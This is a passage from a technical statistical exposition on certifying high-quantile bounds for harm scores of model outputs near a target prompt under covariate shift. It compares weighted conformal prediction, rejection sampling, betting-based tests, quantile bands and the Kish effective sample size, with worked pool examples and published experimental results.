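With the pool of 10,000 prompts, the share at infinity is 1/401, or about 0.25%, so the 99% bound is finite but the 99.9% bound is not. A finite 99.9% bound would require a pool of about 25,000 prompts with the same composition. Using each new prompt's own weight would make the 99.9% bound finite for a related question, whose share is only 0.06%, but not for a rewording, and the developer cares most about rewordings.

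Narrowing the kernel makes the problem worse. In the earlier Gaussian example, with 20 close rewordings and 9,000 loosely related prompts, the kernel values add up to about 46 when h = 0.3. The share at infinity is 2.1%, so the 99% bound is infinite. With h = 0.2, the rewordings have nearly all the kernel weight, as the developer wanted, but the sum falls to about 6 and the share at infinity rises to 15%, so even the 90% bound is infinite.

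Pournaderi (2026), in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, measured how often the bound is infinite in simulations with 40 input variables, 500 calibration points and a 90% target. The bound was infinite for 2.7% of test points under a moderate shift and 37.6% under a much larger one. Under the larger shift, average coverage, the share of new scores within the bound, was 93.1% with weights and 64.1% without. The weights corrected for the shift, but part of the coverage came from infinite bounds, which no score can exceed. A developer who reports coverage should also report how many bounds were infinite.

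Weighting can produce infinite bounds even when it is unnecessary. In another of these simulations, the shift barely changed the distribution of the scores. Unweighted calibration covered 90.1% of test points with no infinite bounds, while full weighting gave infinite bounds for 38.2%. Pournaderi therefore proposes computing the weights from a shorter summary of the inputs. In the main simulation, a well-chosen one-dimensional summary reduced the share of infinite bounds from 37.8% to 8.0%. A random eight-dimensional summary, used only for the weights, lowered coverage to 74.4% because it discarded information that affected the scores. To use this approach for harm ratings, a developer would have to know which features of a prompt make a harmful answer more likely, and learning this may take as many scored outputs as the method saves.

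### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 NASA measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They predicted the sound level from five variables, including the frequency and the angle of the wing. In each of 5,000 random splits of the data, they used a quarter of the measurements to fit a linear regression, a quarter for calibration, and half for testing. The score was the absolute error of the prediction, and the target was 90% coverage.

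They created a shift by resampling the test measurements with probability proportional to exp(x₅ − x₁), where x₁ is the logarithm of the frequency and x₅ is the logarithm of a thickness. This expression is also the correct weight, so they could compare how the method performs when the true weights are known and when they are not.

| Test data | Calibration | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Unweighted | 90.2% |
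| Shifted | Unweighted | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Weights from logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shifted | Weights from random forests | 91.0% |

The shift nearly doubled the error rate of the unweighted method, from about 10% to 18%, and the true weights brought it back to the target. But coverage varied more from split to split than it did without a shift. Tibshirani and colleagues suspected that the weights had in effect reduced the number of calibration points. To check, they ran the unweighted method on unshifted test data, with the calibration set reduced to the effective sample size given by a standard formula. The two histograms of coverage nearly matched, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation.

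To estimate the weights, Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell calibration inputs from shifted test inputs and used its odds, p/(1 − p), as the weight. Coverage varied only a little more than with the true weights. The test favoured logistic regression, which assumes that the log odds are a linear function of the inputs, as they were here. Random forests don't make this assumption, but they sometimes set p to exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues kept p between 0.01 and 0.99. Even so, the random-forest weights sometimes gave much longer prediction intervals than the logistic ones.

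Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*, repeated the set-up with 1,000 splits and an 80% target, and added a synthetic dataset. Their method outputs a predictive distribution instead of an interval, and they conjecture, but do not prove, that it is valid under a shift. On both datasets, coverage was too low without weights and correct on average with them. The weighted coverage varied across splits, and a smaller unweighted calibration set reproduced that spread.

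These results are good evidence that the method works as the theorem predicts when the weights are right. They are less informative about harm scores near a target prompt, because the airfoil data have five variables while an embedding has hundreds, and because a 90% target is far easier to meet than a 99% one.

### An average over calibration sets

With or without weights, the next-output guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, so it doesn't protect a developer who draws an unlucky set and keeps using it.

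Pournaderi (2026) notes in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that, even without a shift, about half of all large calibration sets give coverage below the target when the scores are continuous. Weighting usually makes coverage vary more from one calibration set to another. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) compares ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data with the weighted version on shifted data, both with an 80% target, and finds that the weighted version produces very low and very high coverage more often.

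In *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi derives the distribution of the coverage for large calibration sets. At a high quantile level, the variance of the coverage depends mainly on the average weight of the prompts whose outputs lie above the quantile. The bound is therefore least reliable when the worst outputs come from the prompts closest to the target, which is probably usual for harmful requests.

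The pool of 10,000 shows the size of the effect. Suppose that the scores are continuous and that only rewordings ever produce outputs above the neighbourhood's true 99% quantile. Since rewordings are half of the neighbourhood, 2% of their outputs must exceed it. The single threshold falls below the true quantile whenever three or fewer of the 200 scored rewordings exceed it, and this happens in 43% of calibration sets. If the outputs above the quantile come only from the 800 related questions, the figure is 19%. (These percentages are calculations for this example, with the group sizes held fixed, and not published results.)

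A developer can turn the average guarantee into one about the calibration set in hand, but this needs much more data near the target. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average. If the share of outputs above the bound averages at most 0.05% over calibration sets, it can exceed 1% in at most one set in twenty. To have 95% confidence in a 99% bound, the developer would therefore use weighted conformal prediction to compute a 99.95% bound. The kernel values would then have to add up to 1,999, five times their total in the pool. With equal weights, that means 1,999 prompts near the target, whereas taking the largest score as a high-confidence bound requires only 299.

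## A high-confidence bound on the quantile itself

Turning the next-output guarantee into a high-confidence one wastes data because the conversion relies on an average over calibration sets. The developer can instead bound the neighbourhood's quantile directly. One way is to discard calibration prompts at random until the rest form an ordinary sample from the neighbourhood, then apply the binomial rule. Another is to keep every score and test successive thresholds to see whether too much of the weight lies above each one.

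### Rejection sampling

Park and colleagues discard prompts by rejection sampling, a technique that John von Neumann published in 1951. Adapted to a kernel, the procedure has three steps:

1. For each calibration prompt xᵢ, draw a random number Vᵢ, uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Keep the prompt and its score if Vᵢ ≤ k(xᵢ, x0)/k_max, where k_max is the largest value the kernel can take.
3. Apply the binomial rule to the N scores that remain.

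The resulting bound satisfies the high-confidence guarantee for the neighbourhood, where the probability now covers both the calibration set and the random numbers.

To see why, let b be an upper limit on the weights, and suppose the developer keeps a prompt with probability w(x)/b. Write p and q for the densities of prompts under P and Q. The source produces prompt x and the developer keeps it with density p(x) · w(x)/b, which equals q(x)/b because w = q/p. The density of kept prompts is therefore proportional to q, so each one is a draw from Q. The decision to keep a prompt depends on its text and a random number, not on its score, so under score stability the kept scores are distributed as they would be in the neighbourhood. For every value of N, the binomial rule fails with probability at most δ, so its overall failure probability is also at most δ.

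Park and colleagues state the step with the full weights. With a kernel, the unknown constant cancels here too:

w(x)/b = (k(x, x0)/E_P[k]) / (k_max/E_P[k]) = k(x, x0)/k_max.

k_max has to be at least as large as the kernel value of any prompt the source could produce, so it can't be set to the largest kernel value in the calibration set. Setting k_max too high is safe, but doubling it halves the number of prompts kept. For the kernels used here, k_max is 1.

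### The bound for the pool of 10,000

From the pool of 10,000 prompts, the developer keeps all 200 rewordings, keeps each of the 800 related questions with probability 1/4, and discards the rest. On average, 400 prompts remain, with a standard deviation of about 12.

The largest of the 400 kept scores falls below the 99% quantile with probability at most 0.99^400, or about 0.018. This is less than 0.05, so that score is a valid upper bound on the quantile with 95% confidence. Using the second-largest score instead raises the failure probability to about 0.09, which is above the 0.05 limit.

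In the earlier example, the two highest scores with positive weight were 0.92 for a related question and 0.90 for a rewording. The developer always keeps the rewording but keeps the related question only a quarter of the time, so the bound is 0.92 with probability 1/4 and 0.90 with probability 3/4. Weighted conformal prediction gave 0.70 on the same data. The bound here is higher because its guarantee doesn't average over calibration sets.

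Two developers with identical data can report different bounds, which is uncomfortable. This also invites cheating, because a developer who gets 0.92 can draw new random numbers until the bound is 0.90. The theorem covers only one draw. A developer who wants a second chance can decide beforehand to draw twice, use δ = 2.5% each time, and report the lower of the two bounds. Each draw must then leave at least 368 prompts, which it nearly always does with this pool.

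The method can also leave too few prompts. Bounding the 99% quantile with 95% confidence requires at least 299 kept prompts, so the kernel values have to add up to somewhat more than 299. That is three times the minimum for a finite next-output bound. In the earlier Gaussian example, the kernel values add up to far less than 299 with either bandwidth.

### Rejection sampling on image labels

Park and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers that output a set of possible labels. An error is a set that leaves out the true label, which corresponds here to an output that scores above the bound. A larger set corresponds to a higher bound. They used DomainNet, a collection of images in 345 classes and six styles. They calibrated on 50,000 images from a mixture of all the styles and tested on one style at a time. They allowed an error rate of 10% and set δ to one in 100,000. The table gives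 averages over 100 trials for two of the styles.

| Method | Sketches: error | Sketches: labels per set | Infographics: error | Infographics: labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial rule, no weights | 14.2% | 13 | 36.3% | 36 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 11.6% | 19 | 11.4% | 165 |
| Worst-case correction | 2.0% | 142 | 0.0% | 345 |
| Rejection sampling | 9.7% | 28 | 8.5% | 203 |

No event can be more than b times as likely under Q as under P, so the worst-case correction requires the error rate on the source to be at most 10% divided by b. The correction is valid, but for infographics its sets contained every label, which made them useless. Rejection sampling kept the error rate within the 10% limit on average for all six styles, with much smaller sets.

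Weighted conformal prediction missed the target slightly, probably because Park and colleagues had to estimate the weights with a classifier and those estimates contained errors. The method's weaker guarantee doesn't fully explain the miss, since that guarantee concerns exactly this kind of average. Rejection sampling used the same kind of estimates, but the very small δ gave it a safety margin.

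That margin did not help when the estimates were worse. Park and colleagues also calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested on blurred, noisy or adversarially altered ones. Rejection sampling returned all 1,000 labels for every image, which they suspect was because the weights were badly calibrated. Putting intervals around the estimated weights made the sets useful again.

### Testing one threshold at a time

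Rejection sampling throws away about 600 of the 1,000 scores with positive weight. Direct weighting uses them all. The share of the neighbourhood's outputs that score above a threshold t is

Q(S > t) = E_P[k(X, x0) · 1{S > t}] / E_P[k(X, x0)],

where S is the score. The denominator is positive, so multiplying by it shows that Q(S > t) ≤ α exactly when

E_P[k(X, x0) · (1{S > t} − α)] ≤ 0.

This turns a question about a quantile under Q into one about a mean under P, which again doesn't involve the unknown constant. For the 99% quantile, a rewording contributes −0.01 to the average if its score is at or below t, and 0.99 if it is above. A related question contributes −0.0025 or 0.2475, respectively, and a prompt with zero weight contributes 0.

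The developer tests the hypothesis that the true mean is above zero, which would mean t is too low. The probability that the test wrongly rejects this hypothesis must be at most δ. If the test rejects it, t is a valid bound with confidence 1 − δ.

To find a low threshold, the developer fixes a list in advance (such as 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, ...), tests the thresholds from highest to lowest, and stops at the first failure. The last threshold to pass is the bound. Testing many thresholds normally requires a smaller δ for each test, but the order makes that unnecessary here. The developer can report an invalid bound only if the highest threshold that is too low passes its test, because all the other invalid thresholds come later. This happens with probability at most δ.

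*High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure, known as fixed-sequence testing. The paper compares the mean of w times the loss with α, which requires the full weights. The version above is a small rearrangement that needs only the kernel.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality is too weak

Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest test for a mean. For n independent values in a range of width r, the true mean exceeds the sample mean by more than

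r · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

with probability at most δ. In the pool, n is 10,000 and r is 1, so at 95% confidence the allowance is 0.0122. Now take the best possible case, in which no output scores above t. Every contribution is then −α times the kernel value, and since the kernel values average 0.04, the sample mean is −0.04α. The test passes only if 0.04α is at least 0.0122, which means α of about 31% or more. With 10,000 scored prompts and not one bad output, the developer can't certify anything above roughly the 69% quantile.

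If the developer drops the 9,000 prompts with zero weight, the allowance grows to 0.0387, but the average kernel value rises to 0.4, so the developer can certify a higher quantile, up to about 90%. Reaching 99% this way would take about 94,000 prompts with positive weight, in the same proportions and with no score above t, whereas 1,000 are enough with rejection sampling.

The inequality is so loose because it uses only the range of the values, so it has to allow for half of the contributions being near the bottom of the range and half near the top. For a rare event, however, nearly all of the contributions are close to zero.

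### Tests that adapt to the variance

A better test takes account of how much the contributions actually vary. The empirical Bernstein inequality replaces Hoeffding's allowance with

σ̂ · √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 7r ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)),

where σ̂ is the sample standard deviation. If no score is above t, σ̂ is tiny and the square-root term almost vanishes. The last term still depends on the range, but it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while Hoeffding's allowance shrinks only with 1/√n. With the 1,000 positive-weight prompts, the developer can certify up to the 97.7% quantile. Reaching 99% takes about 2,250 of them.

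Tests based on betting do better still. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that outputs will score at or below t. Each calibration prompt multiplies the gambler's capital by

1 − ν · k(x, x0) · (1{S > t} − α),

where the stake ν is small enough that the capital can't become negative. If t is too low, the average of k(x, x0) · (1{S > t} − α) is above zero, so each bet loses money on average and the expected final capital is below 1. By Markov's inequality, the capital then ends at 20 or more with probability at most 1/20. A gambler who does finish with at least 20 units has shown, with 95% confidence, that t is a valid bound.

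The largest possible stake in the pool is ν = 1/0.99. If no score is above t, every rewording multiplies the capital by 1.0101 and every related question by 1.0025, and the gambler ends with 56 units. At t = 0.90, the related question that scored 0.92 multiplies the capital by 0.75. The final capital is 42, so 0.90 passes. At t = 0.89, the rewording that scored 0.90 also exceeds the threshold and multiplies the capital by zero, so the bound is 0.90.

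This matches the more common result of rejection sampling because, at the full stake, the final capital is exactly an average over every possible outcome of the random discarding. An outcome counts as 1/0.99^N if no kept score exceeds t, and as zero otherwise. The factor of 0.75 appears because, in three quarters of outcomes, the developer discards the related question that scored 0.92. Betting at the full stake therefore averages out the randomness in rejection sampling, so every developer with the same data gets the same answer.

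| Test at 95% confidence | Highest quantile it can certify if no score is above t | 99% bound for the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, all 10,000 prompts | 69% | 1.0 |
| Hoeffding, 1,000 with positive weight | 90% | 1.0 |
| Empirical Bernstein, 1,000 with positive weight | 97.7% | 1.0 |
| Rejection sampling, about 400 kept | 99.3% | 0.90 or 0.92 |
| Betting at the full stake | 99.3% | 0.90 |

(The figures in the table, like the others for the pool, are calculations for this example and not published results.)

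### Choosing the stake

The full stake suits a small pool, where even one rewording scoring above the bound would prevent the guarantee at any stake. In a larger pool it would be a mistake, because one such rewording wipes out the capital.

Suppose the pool were ten times as large, with the same composition. Rejection sampling would keep about 4,000 prompts, and the binomial rule would allow 29 of them to score above the bound. A gambler with a stake of 0.4 would do slightly worse if all the high scores came from rewordings, tolerating 25 above the threshold. If they all came from related questions, the gambler would do slightly better, tolerating 123 with a combined kernel value of 30.75. Rejection sampling does worse on related questions because it adds noise by keeping only a random subset of them. Out of 116 such questions, the developer would keep 29 on average, but the number would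 vary by about 5 in either direction. The developer always keeps rewordings, so they add no such noise.

Direct weighting is therefore most useful when many of the worst outputs come from prompts at intermediate distances from the target. If almost all of them come from the closest rewordings, rejection sampling works about as well.

The developer has to fix the stake in advance or adjust it using only the prompts already processed. Almeida and colleagues adjust it with a formula by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas that raises the stake when the values so far have varied little. Their test also passes if the capital reaches 1/δ at any point, even if it later falls to zero.

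The order of the data therefore matters. In the pool, a gambler betting the full stake exceeds 20 units after about 750 positive-weight prompts without a high score. If the high-scoring rewordings all come after that, a threshold below their scores passes. The 5% failure probability covers this when the order is random, but not when the prompts are sorted by source with the harmless sources first. Almeida and colleagues recommend shuffling the data several times and averaging the capital over the shuffles.

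### Direct weighting against rejection sampling

Almeida and colleagues compared the two approaches on a fraud detector and on DomainNet. For the detector, they divided bank transactions into three groups by credit risk, so that the groups differed only by covariate shift. They calibrated on two groups and tested on the third, aiming for a false positive rate (the share of honest transactions flagged as fraud) of at most 5% with 95% confidence. They repeated the calibration 1,000 times on different subsamples and checked the 95th percentile of the false positive rate, which should be at most 5%.

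Without weights, this percentile was about twice the limit for the high-risk group and needlessly low for the other two. Both weighted methods met the limit except in the medium-risk group, where the excess was about a quarter of a percentage point, probably because of errors in the estimated weights. Direct weighting missed less fraud than rejection sampling in all three groups because it allowed a less cautious detector. Among the tests for the mean, betting was less conservative than both empirical Bernstein and Hoeffding–Bentkus, a refinement of Hoeffding's inequality.

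The weighted methods did less well on DomainNet, where they met the target of at most 10% errors with 95% confidence for only two of the six styles, photographs and quick drawings. Almeida and colleagues conclude that covariate shift doesn't hold there, meaning that the same image features go with different labels in different styles. Direct weighting gave smaller label sets than rejection sampling but larger violations. Rejection sampling seems safer partly because it is inefficient, which loosens the bound and leaves some margin for a wrong assumption. This may also be why Park and colleagues saw no such violations on the same images, as their δ was 5,000 times smaller and they reported average errors, not a high percentile.

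The betting, empirical Bernstein and Hoeffding–Bentkus tests hold at every sample size, as does the binomial rule after rejection sampling, but all of them assume that the weights are correct and that the developer knows an upper limit on them. Almeida and colleagues estimated the weights and used the largest estimate as the limit, so the guarantees in these experiments were approximate. When they multiplied the limit by up to three, the betting test became steadily more conservative. They also tried a test based on the normal distribution, which needs no limit but is valid only as the sample becomes very large. This test is poorly suited to rare, extreme scores because even a large sample contains few informative outputs.

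With a chosen kernel, the developer knows the kernel values and k_max exactly, so the finite-sample guarantees apply in full, as long as the scores are stable.

Almeida and colleagues also tried to reduce the variance further by subtracting a multiple of w − 1 from each weighted loss, which doesn't change the mean because the weights average 1 under the source. They used half of the data to estimate the best multiple, and the results got worse because only the other half was left for the test. The kernel version of the test already makes this correction by subtracting α inside the bracket. This fixes the multiple at α, so no data is needed to estimate it.

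### Bands that cover every quantile

These bounds are valid for a single quantile level, chosen in advance. A developer who expects a regulator to ask about the 95% quantile one month and the 99% quantile the next may want a band, a set of bounds that hold for all levels at once. Snell and colleagues construct such bands from a sorted sample of losses. They assume that the sample comes from the distribution of interest, so a developer with a graded kernel would apply rejection sampling first and compute the band from the kept scores. (*Prompt Risk Control* handles shifted prompts in this way.)

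A high-confidence bound on the quantile comes from a curve that, with probability 1 − δ, lies nowhere above the true distribution function F(t), the share of outputs that score at or below t. When it does, any t where the curve reaches 99% is an upper bound on the 99% quantile, because F(t) is also at least 99% there. The same reasoning applies at any other level.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov band takes the observed share of scores at or below t and subtracts the same allowance everywhere. A simple formula for it, which is slightly conservative in small samples, is

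ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The bound on the τ-quantile is then the score at rank n(τ + ε), rounded up. The allowance ε is reasonable in the middle of the distribution but far too large near the top. With 400 kept prompts, ε is 6.1 percentage points, so the highest level with a bound below 1.0 is about 93.9%. Getting such a bound for the 99% quantile would require nearly 15,000 kept prompts, as many as Vovk's formula based on Hoeffding's inequality requires.

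The Berk–Jones band varies its allowance with the rank. For continuous scores, the share of the population below the i-th smallest of n scores follows a Beta(i, n − i + 1) distribution, which is much narrower for ranks near 1 or n than for ranks in the middle. The band's lower limit on F at the i-th smallest score is a low quantile of that distribution. The probability of error is the same at every rank and is set so that all the limits hold at once with probability 1 − δ.

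In the photograph experiment, Snell and colleagues bounded the 90% quantile from 500 images. The bands that hold at all levels gave bounds of 0.179 (Berk–Jones) and 0.287 (Kolmogorov–Smirnov), while the binomial rule, which holds only at the 90% level, gave 0.166. They were choosing among 500 settings of the classifier, so each bound used δ = 0.05/500. At that δ, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound is the third-largest of the 500 losses, and the binomial bound is roughly the 27th-largest.

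The Berk–Jones band therefore loosens the bound only slightly at the 90% level with 500 images. It loosens it more in the pool, where the data are barely sufficient for the 99% quantile. The largest of 400 scores falls below that quantile with probability 1.8%. The band's total error probability of 5% has to cover all 400 ranks, which leaves less than 1.8% for the largest score, so that score can't serve as the band's 99% bound.

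Snell and colleagues also propose truncated versions that ignore ranks the developer doesn't need. If the developer wants only levels of 99% and above, the truncated band for 400 scores reduces to the largest score, the same bound the binomial rule gives. Truncation can also tighten the bound for a range of levels. For the average loss between the 85% and 95% quantiles of the photographs, the two-sided truncated band gave a bound of 0.182, compared with 0.189 for the full Berk–Jones band and 0.581 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov band. The actual value under the two-sided truncated band was 0.137.

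The truncated bands fail nearly as often as the 5% allowed. In 1,000 trials with a fixed classifier on each of two other datasets, the two-sided version lay above the true distribution function somewhere in 4.1% and 4.3% of trials. The bounds on the average loss failed in at most 0.5% of trials. A band can be wrong at one level while the bound on an average over many levels still holds, so a developer who only wants the average gets a more conservative bound than necessary.

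### Counting where a batch of outputs can fall

In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) try to recover this unused confidence. Their method concerns a batch of m future losses. The n sorted calibration losses divide the scale into n + 1 bins, and each future loss falls into one of them. If all the losses are independent draws from the same distribution and there are no ties, every possible assignment of counts to the bins is equally likely, with probability m! n!/(m + n)!. With two calibration losses and two future ones, there are six such assignments, each with probability 1/6.

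For each set of counts, the method moves every future loss up to the top of its bin and computes the risk measure from the result. It then sets the bound so that at least a fraction 1 − δ of these results are at or below it. There are too many sets of counts to list, so in practice a program samples them at random.

Shi and colleagues tested the method with 200 calibration losses and batches of 500, on images of intestinal polyps, MS-COCO photographs and online comments. They tuned each classifier to keep its risk below 0.4 with 90% confidence. Snell and colleagues' methods were overly cautious, staying below 0.4 in every trial, while the new method did so in 90% to 96% of trials. For the average loss between the 85% and 95% quantiles on MS-COCO, the typical distance from the target fell from 0.31 to 0.07. For the average over the worst losses, a rival method that relies on a large-sample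 approximation instead of a finite-sample guarantee stayed below 0.4 in only 84% of trials, short of the required 90%.

The improvement is for measures that average over many quantiles, and there is little left to gain at a single level. As the batch grows, the bound on one quantile approaches the ordinary binomial bound, which already uses the exact probabilities. For smaller batches, the bound must be slightly more conservative because the batch's own quantile varies. If the scores are continuous, the largest of 400 kept scores falls below the 99% quantile of a batch of 500 with probability 2.9%, compared with 1.8% for the 99% quantile of the whole neighbourhood. Both are below 5%, so in the pool the developer would report the same bound.

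The proof for the averaged measures also appears to have a gap. The counts are equally likely when both the calibration losses and the future losses are random. The proof uses these same probabilities while holding the calibration losses fixed, but the counts then depend on how much probability the fixed bins contain. This doesn't affect the bound on a single quantile, because whether that bound holds depends only on the counts. An average also depends on the sizes of the losses, which are related to the counts. The experiments show no sign of failure, but they cover only three tasks, so a developer who needs a proven bound on the average of the worst scores should still use the truncated Berk–Jones band.

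## How many calibration prompts the weights leave

A prompt with a small weight adds less information about the neighbourhood than one with a large weight, so 1,000 weighted scores give less information than 1,000 ordinary ones. In the pool of 10,000 prompts, rejection sampling keeps about 400. Statisticians more often use the effective sample size, which is easy to compute and is 640 for the same pool. However, putting that figure straight into the binomial rule would not give a valid bound.

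### The effective sample size

The usual formula bears the name of Leslie Kish, a survey statistician. Suppose the developer estimates the neighbourhood's mean score with the weighted average Σ kᵢSᵢ / Σ kᵢ, where kᵢ is the kernel value of prompt i and Sᵢ its score. Treat the weights as fixed, and suppose that the scores are independent and all have the same variance σ². The weighted average then has variance

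σ² Σkᵢ² / (Σkᵢ)².

An ordinary average of m scores has variance σ²/m. The two variances are equal when

m = (Σkᵢ)² / Σkᵢ²,

and this m is the effective sample size. It equals n if all the weights are equal, and it is close to 1 if a single prompt has nearly all the weight. In the pool, the kernel values add up to 400 and their squares to 200 × 1 + 800 × 0.0625 = 250, so the effective sample size is 400²/250 = 640.

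The same number measures how far the neighbourhood Q is from the source P. In a large calibration set, the average of w is close to 1 and the average of w² is close to E_P[w²], so the effective sample size is close to

n / E_P[w²] = n / (1 + χ²).

The chi-square divergence between Q and P, χ² = E_P[(w − 1)²], is zero when the two distributions are the same. In the pool, w is 25 for a rewording and 6.25 for a related question, so χ² is about 14.6.

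The effective sample size is never below the expected number of prompts that rejection sampling keeps, Σkᵢ/k_max. No kernel value exceeds k_max, so kᵢ² is at most k_max · kᵢ for every prompt, and Σkᵢ² is at most k_max · Σkᵢ. Therefore

(Σkᵢ)² / Σkᵢ² ≥ (Σkᵢ)² / (k_max · Σkᵢ) = Σkᵢ / k_max.

The two sides are equal only if every kernel value is either 0 or k_max, as with a box kernel.

### Why 640 is not a safe number

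With 640 equally weighted scores, the binomial rule would allow two to exceed the 99% bound at 95% confidence. Two out of 640 is 0.31% of the total weight, or a kernel total of 1.25, so the bound for the pool would be 0.85. Rejection sampling keeps 400 scores, allows none to exceed the bound, and gives a bound of 0.90 or 0.92.

Suppose that the scores are continuous and that only rewordings ever score above the true 99% quantile. The bound based on 640 then falls short whenever at most one of the 200 scored rewordings is above that quantile. This happens in 8.9% of calibration sets, although the developer asked for at most 5%. If the outputs above the quantile come only from related questions, the bound falls short in just 0.1% of calibration sets. (These are calculations for this example, with the group sizes held fixed.)

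The difference comes from how many prompts of each kind the developer has. Rewordings are half of the neighbourhood, so a direct sample from Q would need 400 prompts to contain 200 rewordings, and 1,600 to contain 800 related questions. The pool is therefore equivalent to about 400 direct draws if the worst outputs come from rewordings, and about 1,600 if they come from related questions. The figure of 640 is the harmonic mean of the two and is correct only if both groups exceed the quantile equally often.

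Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace this assumption to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong. They estimate that thousands of publications use the formula, yet they could not find a published article with the last steps of its derivation. When the weights are random, the weighted average of any quantity f has variance of approximately

E_Q[w · (f − E_Q[f])²] / n.

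This result comes from the delta method, which approximates a ratio of two random totals by a linear expression. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives the effective sample size the same way. Kong's formula then replaces the average of the product with the product of the averages, E_Q[w] times the variance of f. This replacement lets f cancel when the result is compared with direct sampling, but it ignores any relation between a prompt's weight and how unusual its output is.

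*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns that dropping f may cause a substantial error, but still calls the formula useful when there are many quantities to estimate. A developer interested in one quantile has only one quantity to estimate, which is how often a score exceeds that quantile.

Elvira and colleagues point out other weaknesses in the formula. It always gives a number between 1 and n, so it can't show that a weighted average has infinite variance. This matters mainly for estimated weights, because a kernel with an upper limit and a positive average can't produce infinite variance. The formula also ignores the prompts themselves, which *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016) calls an obvious drawback. If one user pastes the same question 50 times, the formula counts 50 prompts, although they are far from 50 independent draws.

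A low effective sample size is still a reliable warning that coverage may vary widely. Pournaderi proves in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* that, for any rule for choosing a threshold, some distribution of scores makes coverage vary as much, up to a constant factor, as it would with n/(1 + χ²) unweighted scores, where χ² is the chi-square divergence.

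### Same effective sample size, different precision

A simulation in Pournaderi's *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* shows how much the formula can leave out. The inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the score is the size of the prediction error, which tends to grow with the input. Pournaderi compared three shifts with the same chi-square divergence. One puts the weight on inputs with large errors, its mirror image puts it on inputs with small errors, and the third depends on a separate variable unrelated to the errors. With 2,000 calibration points, the effective sample size is 875 in all three cases.

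The table gives the variance of the coverage at the 90% level, multiplied by the number of calibration points. The last two columns are calculated from these variances.

| Where the weight falls | Variance | Standard deviation of coverage, 2,000 points | Equivalent number of unweighted points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large scores | 0.246 | 1.1 percentage points | 730 |
| Small scores | 0.114 | 0.75 percentage points | 1,580 |
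| Unrelated to the scores | 0.206 | 1.0 percentage points | 875 |

In 20,000 simulated calibration sets per shift, the variances agreed with these predictions to within 0.001. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Pournaderi discloses that AI tools helped with the proofs and simulations. However, the variance formula is short enough to check by hand:

α² · E_Q[w] + (1 − 2α) · E_Q[w · 1{S > q}],

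where q is the true quantile. When α is small, the first term is negligible, and the second is roughly α times the average weight of the outputs above the quantile. The number of direct draws that the calibration set is worth is therefore about n divided by that average weight. For the pool this gives 10,000/25 = 400 if the worst outputs come from rewordings and 10,000/6.25 = 1,600 if they come from related questions, as before.

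In the airfoil experiment of Tibshirani and colleagues, the ordinary effective sample size seemed to explain all of the spread in coverage. But they compared histograms, where a discrepancy like the one in the first row of the table would be hard to see because it changes the standard deviation by only about 9%.

Before scoring, the developer doesn't know which prompts will produce the worst outputs. Pournaderi's finite-sample bounds therefore assume the worst case, in which these outputs come from the share α of the neighbourhood with the largest weights. In the pool, rewordings make up half of the neighbourhood, so they could account for all of the worst 1%. The worst-case figure is then 400, the same as the expected number of prompts that rejection sampling keeps.

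The two figures differ when the largest weights belong to a very small part of the neighbourhood. In one of Pournaderi's examples, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source and 1% of the new population, and the two populations are otherwise alike. The subgroup's weight is 21 and everyone else's is 0.99. For an allowed error rate of 5%, 10,000 calibration points have an effective sample size of about 8,300 and a worst-case figure of about 1,900. Rejection sampling keeps only about 480, because it has to discard most of the ordinary points to give the subgroup its 1% share.

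After scoring, the developer can estimate the figure for a particular quantile from the weights of the outputs above it. For the pool this gives about 500, but the estimate depends on only six outputs. It also tends to be too optimistic when the bound is too low, because the bound and the estimated variance are both likely to be too small if the heaviest calibration points happen to score below the quantile. Pournaderi found this problem in simulations with a few very large weights, where bootstrap bounds meant to fail 10% of the time failed in about 13% to 18% of calibration sets.

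Pournaderi also proposes a threshold that uses the relation between weights and scores to reduce the variance. At the 90% level, it would lower the table's 0.246 by 0.002 and its 0.114 by 0.010, but it would lose the finite-sample guarantee. For a bound on harm, these reductions are too small to justify that loss.

### The width of the kernel

A narrower kernel makes the neighbourhood more relevant to the target but leaves fewer prompts. This trade-off is sharp in the earlier Gaussian example, which has 20 close rewordings and 9,000 loosely related prompts. The last column gives the highest quantile the developer can bound with 95% confidence if rejection sampling keeps the expected number of prompts.

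| Bandwidth h | Rewordings' share of the neighbourhood | Effective sample size | Expected number kept | Highest quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 8,548 | 1,234 | 99.8% |
| 0.4 | 3.6% | 5,989 | 410 | 99.3% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 319 | 46 | 93.7% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 20 | 6 | about 60% |

At h = 0.3, the effective sample size exceeds the 299 needed for a 99% bound, but rejection sampling keeps only 46 prompts. At h = 0.4, the developer can bound the 99% quantile, but rewordings make up less than 4% of the neighbourhood. No bandwidth gives this developer a 99% bound for a neighbourhood that consists mainly of rewordings.

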